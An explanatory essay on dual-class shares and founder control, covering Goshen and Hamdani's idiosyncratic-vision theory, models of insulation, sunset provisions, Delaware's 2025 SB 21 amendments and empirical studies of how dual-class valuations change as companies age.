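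CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024) uses the term "principal costs" more broadly than Goshen and Squire do. It counts money that a sole owner spends on her own enjoyment as a principal cost, because the spending lowers the firm's value. Goshen and Squire say that a sole owner who runs her own business can cause competence costs but no conflict costs.

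### When unequal votes add value

Principal-cost theory implies that insulation suits some companies but doesn't specify which. Chemmanur and Jiao (2012), in *Dual class IPOs*, used a formal model to derive conditions under which insulation is beneficial. In the model, a founder is about to sell shares to the public. She knows whether she is talented, but outsiders know only the probability that she is, which Chemmanur and Jiao call her reputation. She must choose between a long-term project and a short-term one. Under a talented founder, the long-term project is worth more but shows fewer early signs of success.

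With one vote per share, a rival may seek control before the long-term project has shown results, and disappointed shareholders may vote for the rival even if he is less able than the founder. A talented founder who fears this may choose the short-term project instead. Shareholders then lose the more valuable project even though no one has challenged the founder.

Chemmanur and Jiao's earlier version, *Dual Class IPOs, Share Recapitalizations, and Unifications* (2006), describes three effects of unequal votes. A talented founder can safely choose the long-term project, which raises the share price. An untalented founder can stop working hard without losing her job, which lowers the share price because investors can't tell talented and untalented founders apart. And any founder is more likely to keep her private benefits, which makes unequal votes attractive to her but adds nothing to the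 value of the shares.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the first two effects compare. Suppose a talented founder's company is worth $150 million with the long-term project and $100 million with the short-term one. An untalented founder's company is worth $80 million if she fears removal and $40 million if she doesn't. If *q* is the founder's reputation, the company is worth 150*q* + 40(1 − *q*) with unequal votes and 100*q* + 80(1 − *q*) with equal votes. Unequal votes are better for investors if *q* exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. If the long-term project added only $10 million instead of $50 million, *q* would have to exceed 80%.

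Chemmanur and Jiao reach the same general result. Founders choose unequal votes when they have a strong reputation and the long-term project is worth much more than the short-term one. In the 2006 version, a company whose first project fails may return to equal votes before it sells more shares, because the failure has hurt the founder's reputation with investors. A founder with small private benefits may choose only a modest voting advantage, so that an able rival could still replace her and investors will pay more for the shares.

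The model makes Goshen and Hamdani's argument somewhat more precise without relying on differences of opinion. Everyone agrees about the founder's reputation and about which project is worth more if she is talented. But the conditions favour founders whom investors already trust, and the founder with the strongest idiosyncratic vision may not be one of them. A founder who highly values private benefits may also choose unequal votes even when this lowers the company's value.

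### Whether separate votes make a founder easier to replace

Adams and Ferreira point out that an arrangement protecting founders who are right also protects those who are wrong. But they also review several models, one of which Ferreira helped to write, in which separating votes from cash-flow rights makes it easier to transfer control to somebody better.

The argument starts from a result that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, some sales that would benefit both will fail, because each has a reason to misstate that valuation to get a better price. A founder with a large block of ordinary shares is in this position. A buyer who wants control must buy her shares, so she has a reason to exaggerate what the company is worth under her management.

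Daniel Ferreira, Emanuel Ornelas and John Turner (2015) considered what would happen if control could be transferred without transferring any shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 million under its founder and $120 million under a rival, and each knows only their own figure. The founder has a right to 40% of the profits. Both report their figures, and whoever reports the higher one takes control. If the founder tells the truth, she loses control, but her stake rises from $40 million to $48 million. If she claims $130 million, she keeps control and forgoes the extra $8 million. She has no reason to lie as long as she gets no private benefits from running the company.

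They also studied companies in which the person in control must own some minimum stake. In these companies, a transfer of control may fail if the founder's stake is too large. The best arrangement pays a departing founder in shares, so she continues to benefit if her successor does well.

Mike Burkart and Samuel Lee (2015) examined takeovers of companies with many small shareholders. In their most extreme case, a buyer offers each shareholder a non-voting share in exchange for a voting one. The shareholders accept because they keep their entire claim on profits and give up only a vote that means little to each of them. The buyer gains control without buying those claims. In earlier work with Christian At, Burkart and Lee found that non-voting shares make takeovers cheaper for buyers who would improve a company, but may also allow takeovers by buyers who would damage it.

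These models weaken the assumption that unequal votes always entrench a founder, but they deal poorly with a mistaken visionary. A founder with most of the votes can reject any offer, so the mechanisms in the models can make her more willing to leave but cannot force her out. Burkart and Lee's exchange offer works on scattered shareholders, who have no such veto. The models also assume that people judge their own abilities correctly. A founder who sincerely but wrongly believed that the company was worth $130 million under her management would report that figure and keep control. The models deal well with hidden facts, whereas Goshen and Hamdani's theory depends mainly on differences of opinion. In both the 2015 models, the new controller may still own too little of the company to run it carefully.

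### What courts and boards should do

Goshen and Hamdani's two main legal conclusions are that courts should not second-guess a controller's decisions unless she has a conflict of interest, and that nobody should take control from her without her consent. They developed both rules for controllers who own a large part of the company, which many dual-class founders do not.

US courts presume that directors with no personal interest in a decision acted in good faith and followed a reasonable process. This presumption, called the business-judgment rule, generally protects directors from liability for negligence. The usual reason for extending it to controlled companies is that a controller with a large stake will be careful with her own money. Goshen and Hamdani argue instead that investors sold her the right to make business judgments and should not be able to take it back by suing. Judges are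 also less able than investors to assess a vision, because they must base their rulings on verifiable facts.

Goshen and Hamdani would apply the rule even if every other shareholder was certain the founder's plan would reduce the company's value. If all the investors in the example sued to stop her, the judge should dismiss the case without forming any opinion about *p*. Goshen and Hamdani are also wary of rules that require independent directors. A founder who cannot convince investors may also fail to convince a sceptical board, so they think she should at least be able to appoint most of its members.

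Together, these rules leave honest mistakes almost unchecked. Goshen and Squire distinguish the right to sue a manager for breaking a duty from the right to remove her without proving anything. Lawsuits work mainly against self-serving conduct, since it is hard to prove that bad results came from poor judgment and not bad luck, so votes are the main remedy for incompetence. Shareholders cannot vote out an insulated founder, and the business-judgment rule protects her from most lawsuits over honest decisions. If they think she is making an honest mistake, they can only try to persuade her.

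The requirement of consent comes from a distinction in legal theory between liability rules and property rules. A liability rule lets someone take what you own if they pay a price a court considers fair, while a property rule requires your agreement. Goshen and Hamdani argue that control needs a property rule because a court would have to value the founder's shares by a standard that leaves out her vision. In the example, a court might award her $24 million for a 40% stake, based on what the company would fetch if it closed, when she thinks the stake is worth $48 million.

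She may still sell voluntarily, at a premium that reflects the profits she expected from her strategy. Goshen and Hamdani concede that the other shareholders might have a claim to the same price, since she had promised them a proportionate share of those profits.

Goshen and Hamdani illustrate how far the protection extends with a bank that must increase its capital to meet new requirements, either by issuing shares or by selling a subsidiary. Its controller owns 51% of the shares and has no money to buy more. If the bank has 100 shares, issuing two to other people would leave her with exactly half the votes. Goshen and Hamdani say that the board should sell the subsidiary simply because issuing shares would end her control, even if issuing them would be better for the company.

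They cite two Delaware cases in support. In *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), the court held that a board could not dilute a controller's majority unless she threatened a serious breach of her duties. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), directors had diluted a controller to save the company from insolvency, and the court found that they had breached their duties to him.

Goshen and Hamdani justify this result by the investors' original consent. Shareholders who bought into a controlled bank accepted that its controller would stay in control, and they presumably paid a price that reflected it. But the controller in the example is just short of money and has no particular plan for the bank that issuing shares would disrupt. Goshen and Hamdani would protect her anyway, because courts cannot evaluate a controller's vision and so cannot reliably tell which controllers have one.

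## What the founder must stake, and for how long

If courts cannot tell which controllers have a vision, investors need another protection from founders who only claim to have one. Goshen and Hamdani rely mainly on the controller's own money being invested in the company. They developed their argument for founders who own a large part of their companies, and they were more cautious about unequal voting rights than later uses of their work suggest.

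### The preference for concentrated ownership

Goshen and Hamdani rate each ownership structure by how much it exposes investors to the two kinds of agency costs and how much freedom it gives the founder to pursue her vision.

| Ownership | Risk of mismanagement | Risk of taking | Room for the founder's vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed | Low | Low | Low |
| Concentrated | Low | Medium | High |
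| Dual-class | High | High | High |

By these ratings, a dual-class structure gives the founder no more freedom than concentrated ownership and costs investors more. Its advantage is that she doesn't have to be rich. Goshen and Hamdani accept that a founder with a strong vision may not be able to afford half of a very large company, and that investors who believe in her abilities may agree to unequal voting rights. But they thought such agreements were uncommon because investors recognised the risk. They reason that if vision alone could persuade investors, founders would not need to hold a large stake as well. They want the law to preserve the link between a controller's freedom and her investment.

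This condition is easy to overlook. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, cite the 2016 article among the arguments for dual-class shares. Aran and Pollman, in *Ousted*, likewise report that some people value these structures because they protect founders' idiosyncratic visions. The 2016 article argues that secure control can benefit all shareholders, but it offers much weaker support for a founder keeping control after selling most of her shares.

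Its explanation of why unequal votes were rare also fits poorly now that about a third of newly listed US companies have them. Investors may have come to trust founders more, or founders may have more bargaining power, as Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues found. The ratings also leave out a lot of variation. A dual-class founder who owns 40% of her company has nearly as much to lose as a majority owner, but one who owns 4% has much less.

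### What a large stake reveals

A founder with a large stake bears much of any loss she causes. She also can't walk away quickly, because a controlling block is hard to sell. Goshen and Hamdani argue that investors will assess her claims differently when she is risking her own money on them.

The size of the stake matters because a founder may be insincere. The company in the example can either close and pay its shareholders $60 million, or continue and pay them $300 million with probability *p*. Suppose the founder tells investors that *p* is 0.4 but privately agrees with them that it is 0.1. Continuing would then pay shareholders $30 million less on average than closing, but it would keep her in charge, which is worth *b* to her in salary, status or enjoyment.

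If she owns a fraction *s* of the company, her share of the loss is 30*s*, so she continues if *b* exceeds 30*s*. With a 50% stake, she continues only if staying in charge is worth more than $15 million to her, and with a 10% stake that threshold falls to $3 million.

A founder who really believes that *p* is 0.4 continues in both cases, because she expects her shares to gain. Investors can therefore learn from a founder's decision to continue, and they learn more if her stake is large. Suppose half of all founders are sincere, and insincere founders value staying in charge at amounts spread evenly between zero and $20 million. If every founder owns 50%, only a quarter of the insincere ones continue, so a founder who continues has an 80% chance of being sincere. If every founder owns 10%, 85% of the insincere ones continue, and the chance falls to 54%.

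A large stake is evidence that a founder believes what she says, but not that she is right. If she wrongly believes that *p* is 0.4, a larger stake only increases what she expects to gain by continuing. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that founders with a lot at risk still make costly mistakes, but think they have more reason to avoid them. That is plausible when extra effort would improve the decision. Suppose a review of the plan would take $2 million worth of the founder's time and add $10 million to the company's expected value. She would do it if she owned 50% of the company but not if she owned 10%. A review helps less when the two sides disagree about something that no available evidence can settle.

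Insincere founders also pose a problem for the theory. Goshen and Hamdani would insulate founders because outsiders cannot verify *p*, but for the same reason outsiders cannot prove that a founder is lying about it. Under their rules, a judge would dismiss a lawsuit against an insincere founder as readily as one against a sincere founder. Courts can examine a suspicious payment, but if her private benefit is the pleasure of running the company, there is no payment to examine. Her stake may then be the only real restraint on her, so the case for insulating her weakens as she sells her shares.

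Founders can also loosen this commitment without selling. Aran and Pollman describe companies that lent money to their founders or let them pledge their shares as security for loans. A founder who has borrowed against her shares usually still loses money when the price falls. But she can spend or diversify part of her fortune while keeping all her votes, so investors can infer less about her beliefs from her willingness to hold the shares.

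### When the controller is on both sides of a deal

Even a founder with a sincere vision is entitled only to her proportionate share of the returns. This limit is hard to enforce when the vision requires a deal with another of her businesses. Goshen and Hamdani imagine a founder who owns 60% of a company developing a new product. She sincerely believes that the product needs a component made by only one supplier, which she wholly owns. For every $100 that the company overpays, she loses $60 as its shareholder and gains $100 as the supplier's owner. She therefore has a reason to overpay even if she is right about the component.

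The law could require a majority of the other shareholders to approve the purchase in advance, or it could let the purchase go ahead and have a court decide afterwards whether the terms were fair. Goshen and Hamdani generally prefer later review. Shareholders with a veto might block the purchase because they doubted the product, or threaten to block it to extract concessions. A court that reviews only the price leaves the founder free to pursue her plan.

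The controller gets the stronger protection under this arrangement. She can make the company trade with her at a fair price without the other shareholders' consent, but they need her consent to take control from her, whatever they offer. Goshen and Hamdani accept that some self-dealing will escape review, because stricter rules would interfere too much with the founder's business decisions. They think reviewing deals afterwards suits Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, because it has specialised courts and active shareholder lawyers. They are less confident that it would work in places that lack these.

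A court can easily judge whether a founder is overcharging the company for office space, since other landlords publish their rents. The price of the component is harder to judge because no one else supplies it, and its value to the company depends on whether the product will succeed, which the founder and the other shareholders may disagree about.

Some conflicts of interest arise even when all shareholders are paid proportionately. In *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien* (1971), a controller had a company pay large dividends, allegedly because the controller needed cash. Delaware's Supreme Court declined to review the dividends for fairness because every shareholder had received a proportionate amount. Goshen and Hamdani agree with the decision, though they admit that such dividends can deprive a company of money for profitable investments. To identify the harmful dividends, a judge would have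 to decide which investments the company should have made.

In 2016 Tesla agreed to buy SolarCity, a solar-panel installer, for about $2.6 billion in shares. Elon Musk had an obvious conflict of interest. He owned about 22% of each company and chaired both, and his cousins ran SolarCity, which was short of cash. But he had included solar power in a plan for Tesla that he published in 2006, so he may have sincerely believed the purchase fit his vision for Tesla and also wanted to rescue SolarCity.

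Musk had little to gain from a high price because his stakes in Tesla and SolarCity were nearly equal. For every $100 that Tesla overpaid, he would lose about $22 as a Tesla shareholder and gain about $22 as a SolarCity shareholder. The more serious concern was that he wanted Tesla to buy a struggling company at all.

Tesla shareholders sued over the deal, and in 2018 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, refused to dismiss the lawsuit because it was plausible that Musk controlled Tesla with only 22% of its votes. After a trial, the court assumed in 2022 that he was a controller and applied its strictest test, entire fairness, which examines the process and the price. The judge criticised Musk for being too involved in the board's work on the deal but found the price fair and ruled in his favour. Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 2023.

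This is close to the procedure that Goshen and Hamdani recommend. Tesla completed the purchase, and a court later examined its fairness without deciding whether car makers should sell solar panels. The judge had evidence that would be missing in the component example, because SolarCity's shares had a market price and most of Tesla's unconflicted shareholders had voted for the deal. Even so, the final ruling came almost seven years after the purchase.

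### Changing the votes after investors have bought in

Investors who buy shares in a company with one vote per share expect the founder to lose control if she sells too many of her own. She may later use her votes to remove that limit. One method is tenure voting, which gives extra votes to shares that the same owner has held for a long time. A founder who rarely sells gains votes relative to investors who trade, so she can keep control with a smaller stake.

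In *Williams v. Geier* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court declined to review a tenure-voting plan for fairness. The plan strengthened a family's control, but its terms applied equally to every shareholder. Goshen and Hamdani think courts should protect investors in such cases. In their view, the founder obtained control by committing her own money, so she should not be able to withdraw the money and keep control.

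Facebook's shares already carried unequal votes when it proposed a similar change in 2016. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that Mark Zuckerberg then needed at least 12.8% of the cash-flow rights to keep a majority of the votes. Under the proposal, which passed with his votes, shareholders would have received two non-voting shares for each share they owned. He could have sold all his new shares and kept control with about 4.3% of the cash-flow rights. If he were the insincere founder in the earlier example, the private benefit needed to make him continue would have fallen from about $3.8 million to $1.3 million. Facebook abandoned the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. Bebchuk had submitted an expert report in the case.

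Goshen and Hamdani returned to such disputes in *Corporate Control, Dual Class, and the Limits of Judicial Review* (2020). Their examples included Google's creation of non-voting shares and an attempt by the board of the broadcaster CBS to dilute its controlling shareholder. They argued that courts are poorly placed to judge whether a change in control rights is fair, because the value of those rights depends on the particular company and who controls it. A judge can compare the price of an asset with what others pay for it, but has no similar benchmark for a founder's freedom to carry out her vision.

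That argument is consistent with their view of visions, but it makes their earlier promise to protect investors harder to keep. If judges cannot value a change in control, they cannot easily compensate the shareholders it harms. A separate vote of the other shareholders would avoid the valuation problem. It would also give them a veto over the founder's attempt to improve her side of the bargain, but not over her business plans.

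### Controllers with very small stakes

Bebchuk and Kastiel have made the most detailed case against founders who keep control with little money at risk. Suppose a controller can gain a private benefit *B* through an action that reduces the company's value by Δ*V*. If she owns a fraction α of the company, she profits when her share of the loss, αΔ*V*, is less than *B*, which means Δ*V* is less than *B*/α. The same condition determines the insincere founder's choice, except that here the size of the loss is not specified.

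In Bebchuk and Kastiel's example, an action would give the controller a private benefit of $100 million. If she owns 25% of the company, she will refuse it only if it costs the company more than $400 million. If she cuts her stake to 5% and keeps control, she will refuse only if the cost exceeds $2 billion. The action could be a payment to herself, but it could also be staying on as chief executive when someone else would do better, rejecting a good takeover offer, or buying companies because she enjoys running a larger one.

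A controller with a very small stake faces neither the threat of replacement that restrains hired managers nor the heavy losses that restrain a majority owner. Bebchuk and Kastiel define a small-minority controller as one who owns less than 15% of the company.

In one study, more than 80% of dual-class companies had rules that would let controllers reduce their stakes below 10% without losing control. When the messaging company Snap listed in 2017, its two founders owned about 18% each. They could have sold all but 1.4% each and still controlled the company together. Many controllers keep far more than the rules require.

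The formula is also a limited measure of harm, because it gives the range of damaging actions that would tempt a controller but not how often she could take them. There may be few ways for a founder to gain $100 million by destroying $1.9 billion. A small percentage stake can also be worth a lot of money. A founder who owns 5% of a $1 trillion company has $50 billion at risk, and an action that halved the company's value would cost her $25 billion. She has good reason to avoid disasters, but less reason to avoid losses that are small relative to the whole company.

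Large stakes also have a drawback, because a majority owner with her whole fortune in one company may reject risky projects that diversified shareholders would welcome. A founder who has sold most of her shares can afford to take more risk, which may bring her preferences closer to theirs. Bebchuk and Kastiel acknowledge this advantage but argue that it must be weighed against the problems of entrenchment and weak incentives. The advantage may be considerable for a founder with a long and uncertain project.

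In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) reject the focus on the wedge. They point out that Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose 1932 book started the modern debate, worried about hired managers who answered to millions of powerless shareholders. In their view, a dominant controller solves this problem because she has the power to supervise the managers. But a controller who owns 3% of the company is also risking mostly other people's money, and nobody can supervise her.

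CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma* recommends closer court review where a controller with a small stake can remove directors, even if a decision involves no apparent conflict of interest. Goshen and Hamdani would leave such decisions to the controller, but they justify this partly by her large investment in the company. The proposal therefore conflicts less with their 2016 argument than with attempts to extend it to founders who have sold most of their shares. But the proposal would require judges to assess business strategies, which they do badly no matter how little the founder owns.

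### A new vision under an old agreement

A founder can also change what investors are backing without changing anyone's voting rights. People who bought Facebook shares in 2012 were investing in a social network, but its founder now wants to build superintelligence. Goshen and Hamdani say that investors consented to the founder's control, so it matters whether they consented to one particular plan or to whatever the founder later decided to do.

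Goshen and Hamdani's legal rules imply the broader consent. They want controllers to be free to set the company's direction, and they would protect even a controller who has no particular plan, such as the one in the example of the bank that needs capital. On this view, investors agreed to let her make business judgments, including changes of strategy. Investors who wanted a narrower agreement could have insisted on a charter that limited the company to one line of business.

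The economic argument for respecting the agreement is weaker after a change of vision. Suppose investors estimated that a founder's control of a software company would cost them $18 million, and accepted $20 million for it. Ten years later she decides to spend the profits on rockets, and they estimate the cost of her control at $200 million. They might not have accepted $20 million if they had expected this. Their original estimate should have included some chance that she would change direction, but they could hardly have forecast in detail what she would do.

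Shareholders who buy after she announces the rocket plan pay a price that reflects it, so they have little to complain about. The loss falls on those who already owned shares. The less they could have expected the new plan, the less their earlier consent shows that the arrangement benefits both sides. Her reputation may not carry over either, because success in software is limited evidence of talent in rocketry.

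### Whether control should expire

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that even people who favour unequal votes when a company lists should not want them to last forever. The best person to lead a company in its early years may be a poor choice two decades later, because she has aged or the industry has changed. She has probably also sold shares by then. The benefits of her control therefore tend to shrink while its costs grow. Bebchuk and Kastiel say that later studies of company valuations have confirmed this prediction.

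Their main example is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom. When Viacom adopted shares with unequal votes in 1990, he was one of the most successful people in the business. In 2016, when he was ninety-three, a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer walk, read or speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of the company's equity but had no say in the fight over its control. Snap's founders were still in their twenties when their company listed, so they could remain in control for fifty years or more.

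A founder may keep control even when giving it up would greatly benefit the company. Suppose she owns 10% of the shares and control gives her private benefits worth $80 million. If giving all shares equal votes would add $500 million to the company's value, she would gain $50 million on her shares but lose the $80 million, so she would refuse. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose a sunset, under which the founder's extra voting power would expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller voted to extend it. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked US stock exchanges to require time-based sunsets.

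Goshen's *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (2019) opposes a mandatory expiry date for founder control. His objection fits the theory of principal costs he developed with Squire, in which the best division of control varies from company to company. A single date for all companies would end some founders' control too early and others' too late. Companies and investors can already agree to an expiry date themselves.

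The option to extend does not fully answer this objection. A founder wants insulation because investors may lose faith in her at the wrong moment, and the vote on extension would let them act on their doubts. As the vote approached, she might abandon a valuable long-term project for one that would impress shareholders in time, as the talented founder does in Chemmanur and Jiao's model when a rival threatens her.

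On the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019, Joshua Mitts discussed John Coffee's point that founders who accepted a lower price for their shares to keep control have in effect paid for it. It seems unfair for other shareholders to take that control away without compensation. This is a strong objection to imposing sunsets on companies that are already public, but a much weaker one for future listings, because founders who know their control will expire can charge investors more for their shares.

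The premise that visions take time supports long insulation, but not necessarily permanent insulation. Android, the example Google's founders chose, took about six years to reach critical mass, which would fit within a ten-year sunset. But a founder may start her most important project in the ninth year, so a sunset period that starts when the company lists will suit her first vision better than her later ones.

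In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon criticised fixed periods as arbitrary and gave more support to event-based sunsets. Aran and Pollman list triggers including the founder's death, incapacity or departure, a transfer of her high-vote shares, and a fall in the proportion of such shares. Some are easier to apply than others. For example, an incapacity trigger might not have helped Viacom's investors, because the parties settled the lawsuit before a court decided whether Redstone was competent.

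A sunset that takes effect when the founder's stake falls below a minimum fits the 2016 theory best, because it keeps her control tied to her investment. Bebchuk and Kastiel also discuss this option, so the two sides are closer here than on fixed dates. The level of the minimum matters a great deal, since at 10% the insincere founder would still continue for any private benefit above $3 million. A minimum stake also would not remove a founder who keeps all her shares but is no longer good at the job.

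Unequal voting rights do not always keep a founder in office. Aran and Pollman found that many founders have resigned as chief executive under pressure despite having enough votes to stay. Poor results, legal trouble and angry employees can make the job unattractive, and a founder whose presence is damaging the company may protect her own fortune by leaving. But some founders resist the pressure, and those who resign may keep their votes and later return.

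### Delaware's 2025 amendments

A sunset protects investors only if the founder cannot repeal it. Changes to Delaware law have made this more pressing. In *Controllers Unbound*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) calculate that companies incorporated in Delaware account for 92% of the market value of all US controlled companies. In 2024 Delaware's legislature reversed three recent court decisions, and in 2025 it overhauled the rules for controlling shareholders. In *The New Political Economy*, Rock and Kahan (2026) call the changes unprecedented.

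The 2025 law, known as SB 21, makes it easier for a controller to avoid entire-fairness review of a deal in which she has a conflict. Approval by either independent directors or the other shareholders is now enough. She needs both only if she is buying out the other shareholders to take the company private. Two independent directors can give the directors' approval, and Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that a controller can look for two who are likely to agree with her and replace them if they don't.

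The law also narrows the definition of a controller to shareholders with at least a third of the votes or a contractual right to appoint most of the board, according to Dhruv Aggarwal and Ofer Eldar in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance*. They warn that many founders have great influence without meeting this test. Musk, with 22% of Tesla in 2016, would not have met it. Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in February 2026, according to *The 2024–2026 state corporate-statute reform cycle* (2026).

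Goshen and Hamdani's 2016 argument assumed stronger limits on founders than SB 21 imposes. They would give founders freedom in ordinary business decisions and rely on courts to police self-dealing, but SB 21 lets two directors take the court's place in most cases. SB 21 also weakens one of their arguments about founders' motives. They argued that private benefits could not easily explain why a country that protected investors well had so many controllers. As that protection weakens, a founder's insistence on control becomes poorer evidence that she has a vision.

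Bebchuk and Kastiel predict that controllers will now find it easier to award themselves very large pay packages and to have the company trade with their other businesses. Such trades are a particular concern when a founder, such as Musk, has interests in several companies working on AI. They also expect more plans like Facebook's to distribute non-voting shares, which founders can sell without losing control. They reviewed every charter with a sunset and found that most did not require public investors to approve removing the sunset, so founders could use their own votes to make temporary control permanent.

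A controller might avoid exploiting investors because doing so would reduce the value of her own shares. But under the formula for small stakes, this would deter a founder who owned 10% only if the company lost more than ten times what she gained. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore expect more companies to have controllers, with smaller stakes on average. These predictions are based on incentives, and some founders will care about their reputations or about raising money later.

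Bebchuk and Kastiel also estimate that SB 21 cut Delaware's score on a 0-to-1 index of protection against self-dealing to 0.5, from between 0.75 and 0.9. Fisch (2026) replies that a lower score is bad for investors only if the earlier level of litigation was worth its cost, and that the evidence on this is mixed. She adds that research on self-dealing outside the US mostly concerns companies without dual-class shares.

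Share prices offer a more direct test, because investors take account of both the harm from self-dealing and the savings from fewer lawsuits. In *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, Khoo and Tallarita examined how prices responded to SB 21 and concluded that it had reduced the value of Delaware companies to their shareholders and harmed investors in controlled and dual-class companies. Their results support Bebchuk and Kastiel's side of the dispute, though they measure how investors expected controllers to use their new freedom rather than how controllers have used it.

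## What the evidence on founder-controlled companies shows

Researchers have also followed dual-class companies for years or decades and compared them with single-class companies, in which every share has one vote. When dual-class companies are young and founder-led, they tend to be worth more than similar single-class companies, but as they age they tend to be worth less. It is much harder to show that unequal voting rights cause this pattern.

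### What the theory predicts

If Goshen and Hamdani are right, insulation should help most while a founder is running the company, when outsiders know less than she does or disagree with her, and before her strategy has produced results. It should help less once investors can see whether the strategy worked. Agency costs may meanwhile grow as she sells shares. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, test this combined prediction. The working-paper version expresses it as an equation:

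*Q*(dual) = *Q*(single) + Δ*Q*(vision) + Δ*Q*(agency)

Tobin's *Q* (*Q* for short) is a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. The vision term is the value of leadership that needs protection from outside pressure, and the agency term is the loss from the extra agency costs that unequal votes create. Suppose the two terms are +0.5 and −0.2 when a company lists, and +0.1 and −0.3 eight years later. The company's *Q* is then 0.3 higher than that of a similar single-class company at listing and 0.2 lower eight years later.

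*Q* is an awkward measure of an idiosyncratic vision, because it reflects investors' valuation of the company and not the founder's higher one. A high *Q* at listing shows that investors expect her to do well, but it doesn't show that she sees something they have missed. If founders were often right when investors doubted them, shareholders should later earn unusually high returns. Returns are therefore a better test of the theory, but most of the studies use *Q*.

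### Votes, cash-flow rights and value

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled the 1995–2002 census of US dual-class companies in *Extreme Governance*. Adams and Ferreira's review of this research reports that *Q* was generally lower where the wedge was larger. Among dual-class companies, *Q* was higher where insiders had more cash-flow rights and lower where they had more votes.

This correlation could have other causes, since companies with unequal votes differ from the rest in many ways. Gompers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by using characteristics that might make unequal votes more likely without otherwise affecting value, such as being named after a person. With this method, the apparent harm from voting rights almost disappeared, while the benefit of cash-flow rights generally remained, which gives some support to Goshen and Hamdani's preference for controllers with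 large stakes. However, Adams and Ferreira doubt that a company's name is otherwise unrelated to its value, because being named after a person often indicates that a founder or family is present, which can affect value directly.

Shareholders in these companies earned neither unusually high nor unusually low returns. Gompers and colleagues concluded that investors had already allowed for unequal voting rights in the share price. The returns show no sign that investors had systematically underestimated founders, but family and media companies dominated the sample, so it was poorly suited to finding visionary founders whom investors had misunderstood.

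Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for specific ways in which insiders might waste money. Their largest sample covered 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. According to Adams and Ferreira, a higher ratio of insiders' votes to their cash-flow rights went with four results:

- Investors placed a lower value on each extra dollar of the company's cash.
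- The chief executive received more pay.
- Share prices reacted worse when the company announced an acquisition, and the company was less likely to abandon acquisitions that investors disliked.
- Large capital projects added less to shareholder value.

Higher pay looks like an agency cost. The other results are more ambiguous, because a founder with an idiosyncratic vision would also go ahead with acquisitions that investors disliked. The share price on the day of the announcement reflects investors' opinion of the deal, which may have been wrong.

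Masulis and colleagues did not try to correct for the fact that companies choose their voting structures. Their ratio of votes to cash-flow rights also combines the effects of voting control and economic ownership. An insider with 60% of the votes and 30% of the cash-flow rights has a ratio of 2. If she sells half her economic stake but keeps all her votes, the ratio rises to 4, although she has no more control than before. Some of the harm may therefore come from low ownership rather than strong voting rights.

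Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) followed 2,622 companies that went public between 1990 and 1998, 253 of them dual-class. Investors paid less per dollar of earnings for dual-class companies than for single-class ones, both at listing and in each of the next five years, but the dual-class shares' later returns were not unusually low. The insiders who sold shares at listing seem to have borne the cost of unequal votes, which is consistent with Fischel's argument about pricing.

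### How value changes with age

Cremers and colleagues found 695 companies that went public with unequal votes between 1980 and 2019. They matched 563 of them with similarly profitable single-class companies in the same industry that had listed within two years of them and had between half and twice their assets. Without matching, dual-class companies had a lower average *Q* than single-class companies from the start. They also tended to be larger, older, and in different industries.

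Matching reversed the result for young companies. At the end of the year of listing, the average *Q* was 3.20 for dual-class companies and 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14%. The premium then shrank, and from about the seventh year dual-class companies traded at a discount, which settled at about 0.2. In two of three further tests, the discount appeared only from the ninth year.

The early premium depended on the founder. Among companies that listed from 1995 on, Cremers and colleagues found a founder still in a top position at 52% of dual-class companies and 40% of the matched single-class companies. Adams and Ferreira report a premium at listing, of about 0.7, only for dual-class companies whose founder-managers were younger than the median age of 49. The later discount arose mainly at companies where the wedge between voting rights and equity ownership had widened. Both findings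 fit the prediction that insulation helps most when the founder is active and the company is young.

But a young founder whose company is in fashion may be able to demand both a high share price and control, and the premium will fade as investors lose their enthusiasm. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results are consistent with high valuations leading to unequal voting rights. They found no difference in sales growth after listing between the matched groups, so faster growth does not explain the premium.

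Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely reached similar conclusions in 2019 from data on 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young dual-class companies traded about 9% above single-class ones but lost this advantage as they matured. Their profit margins, productivity and innovation also declined relative to those of single-class companies.

Their working paper has since changed its title, its method and one of its main findings. The August 2026 version of *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019) uses data on 1,151 dual-class companies and concentrates on those that changed their voting structure after listing, so that the same company can be compared before and after the change. For example, if *Q* rises from 1.5 to 1.8 at companies that adopt unequal votes, and from 1.5 to 1.6 over the same years at companies that don't, the estimated effect is 0.3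 minus 0.1, or 0.2.

Across 186 adoptions of unequal votes, *Q* rose by 0.21 in the year of the change relative to companies that kept equal votes. It stayed higher for about five years, but the gain had essentially disappeared after ten. At 224 companies that gave up unequal votes, *Q* fell and later recovered. In both cases, the companies that changed had followed similar trends beforehand to those that didn't, so they were probably not already improving or declining.

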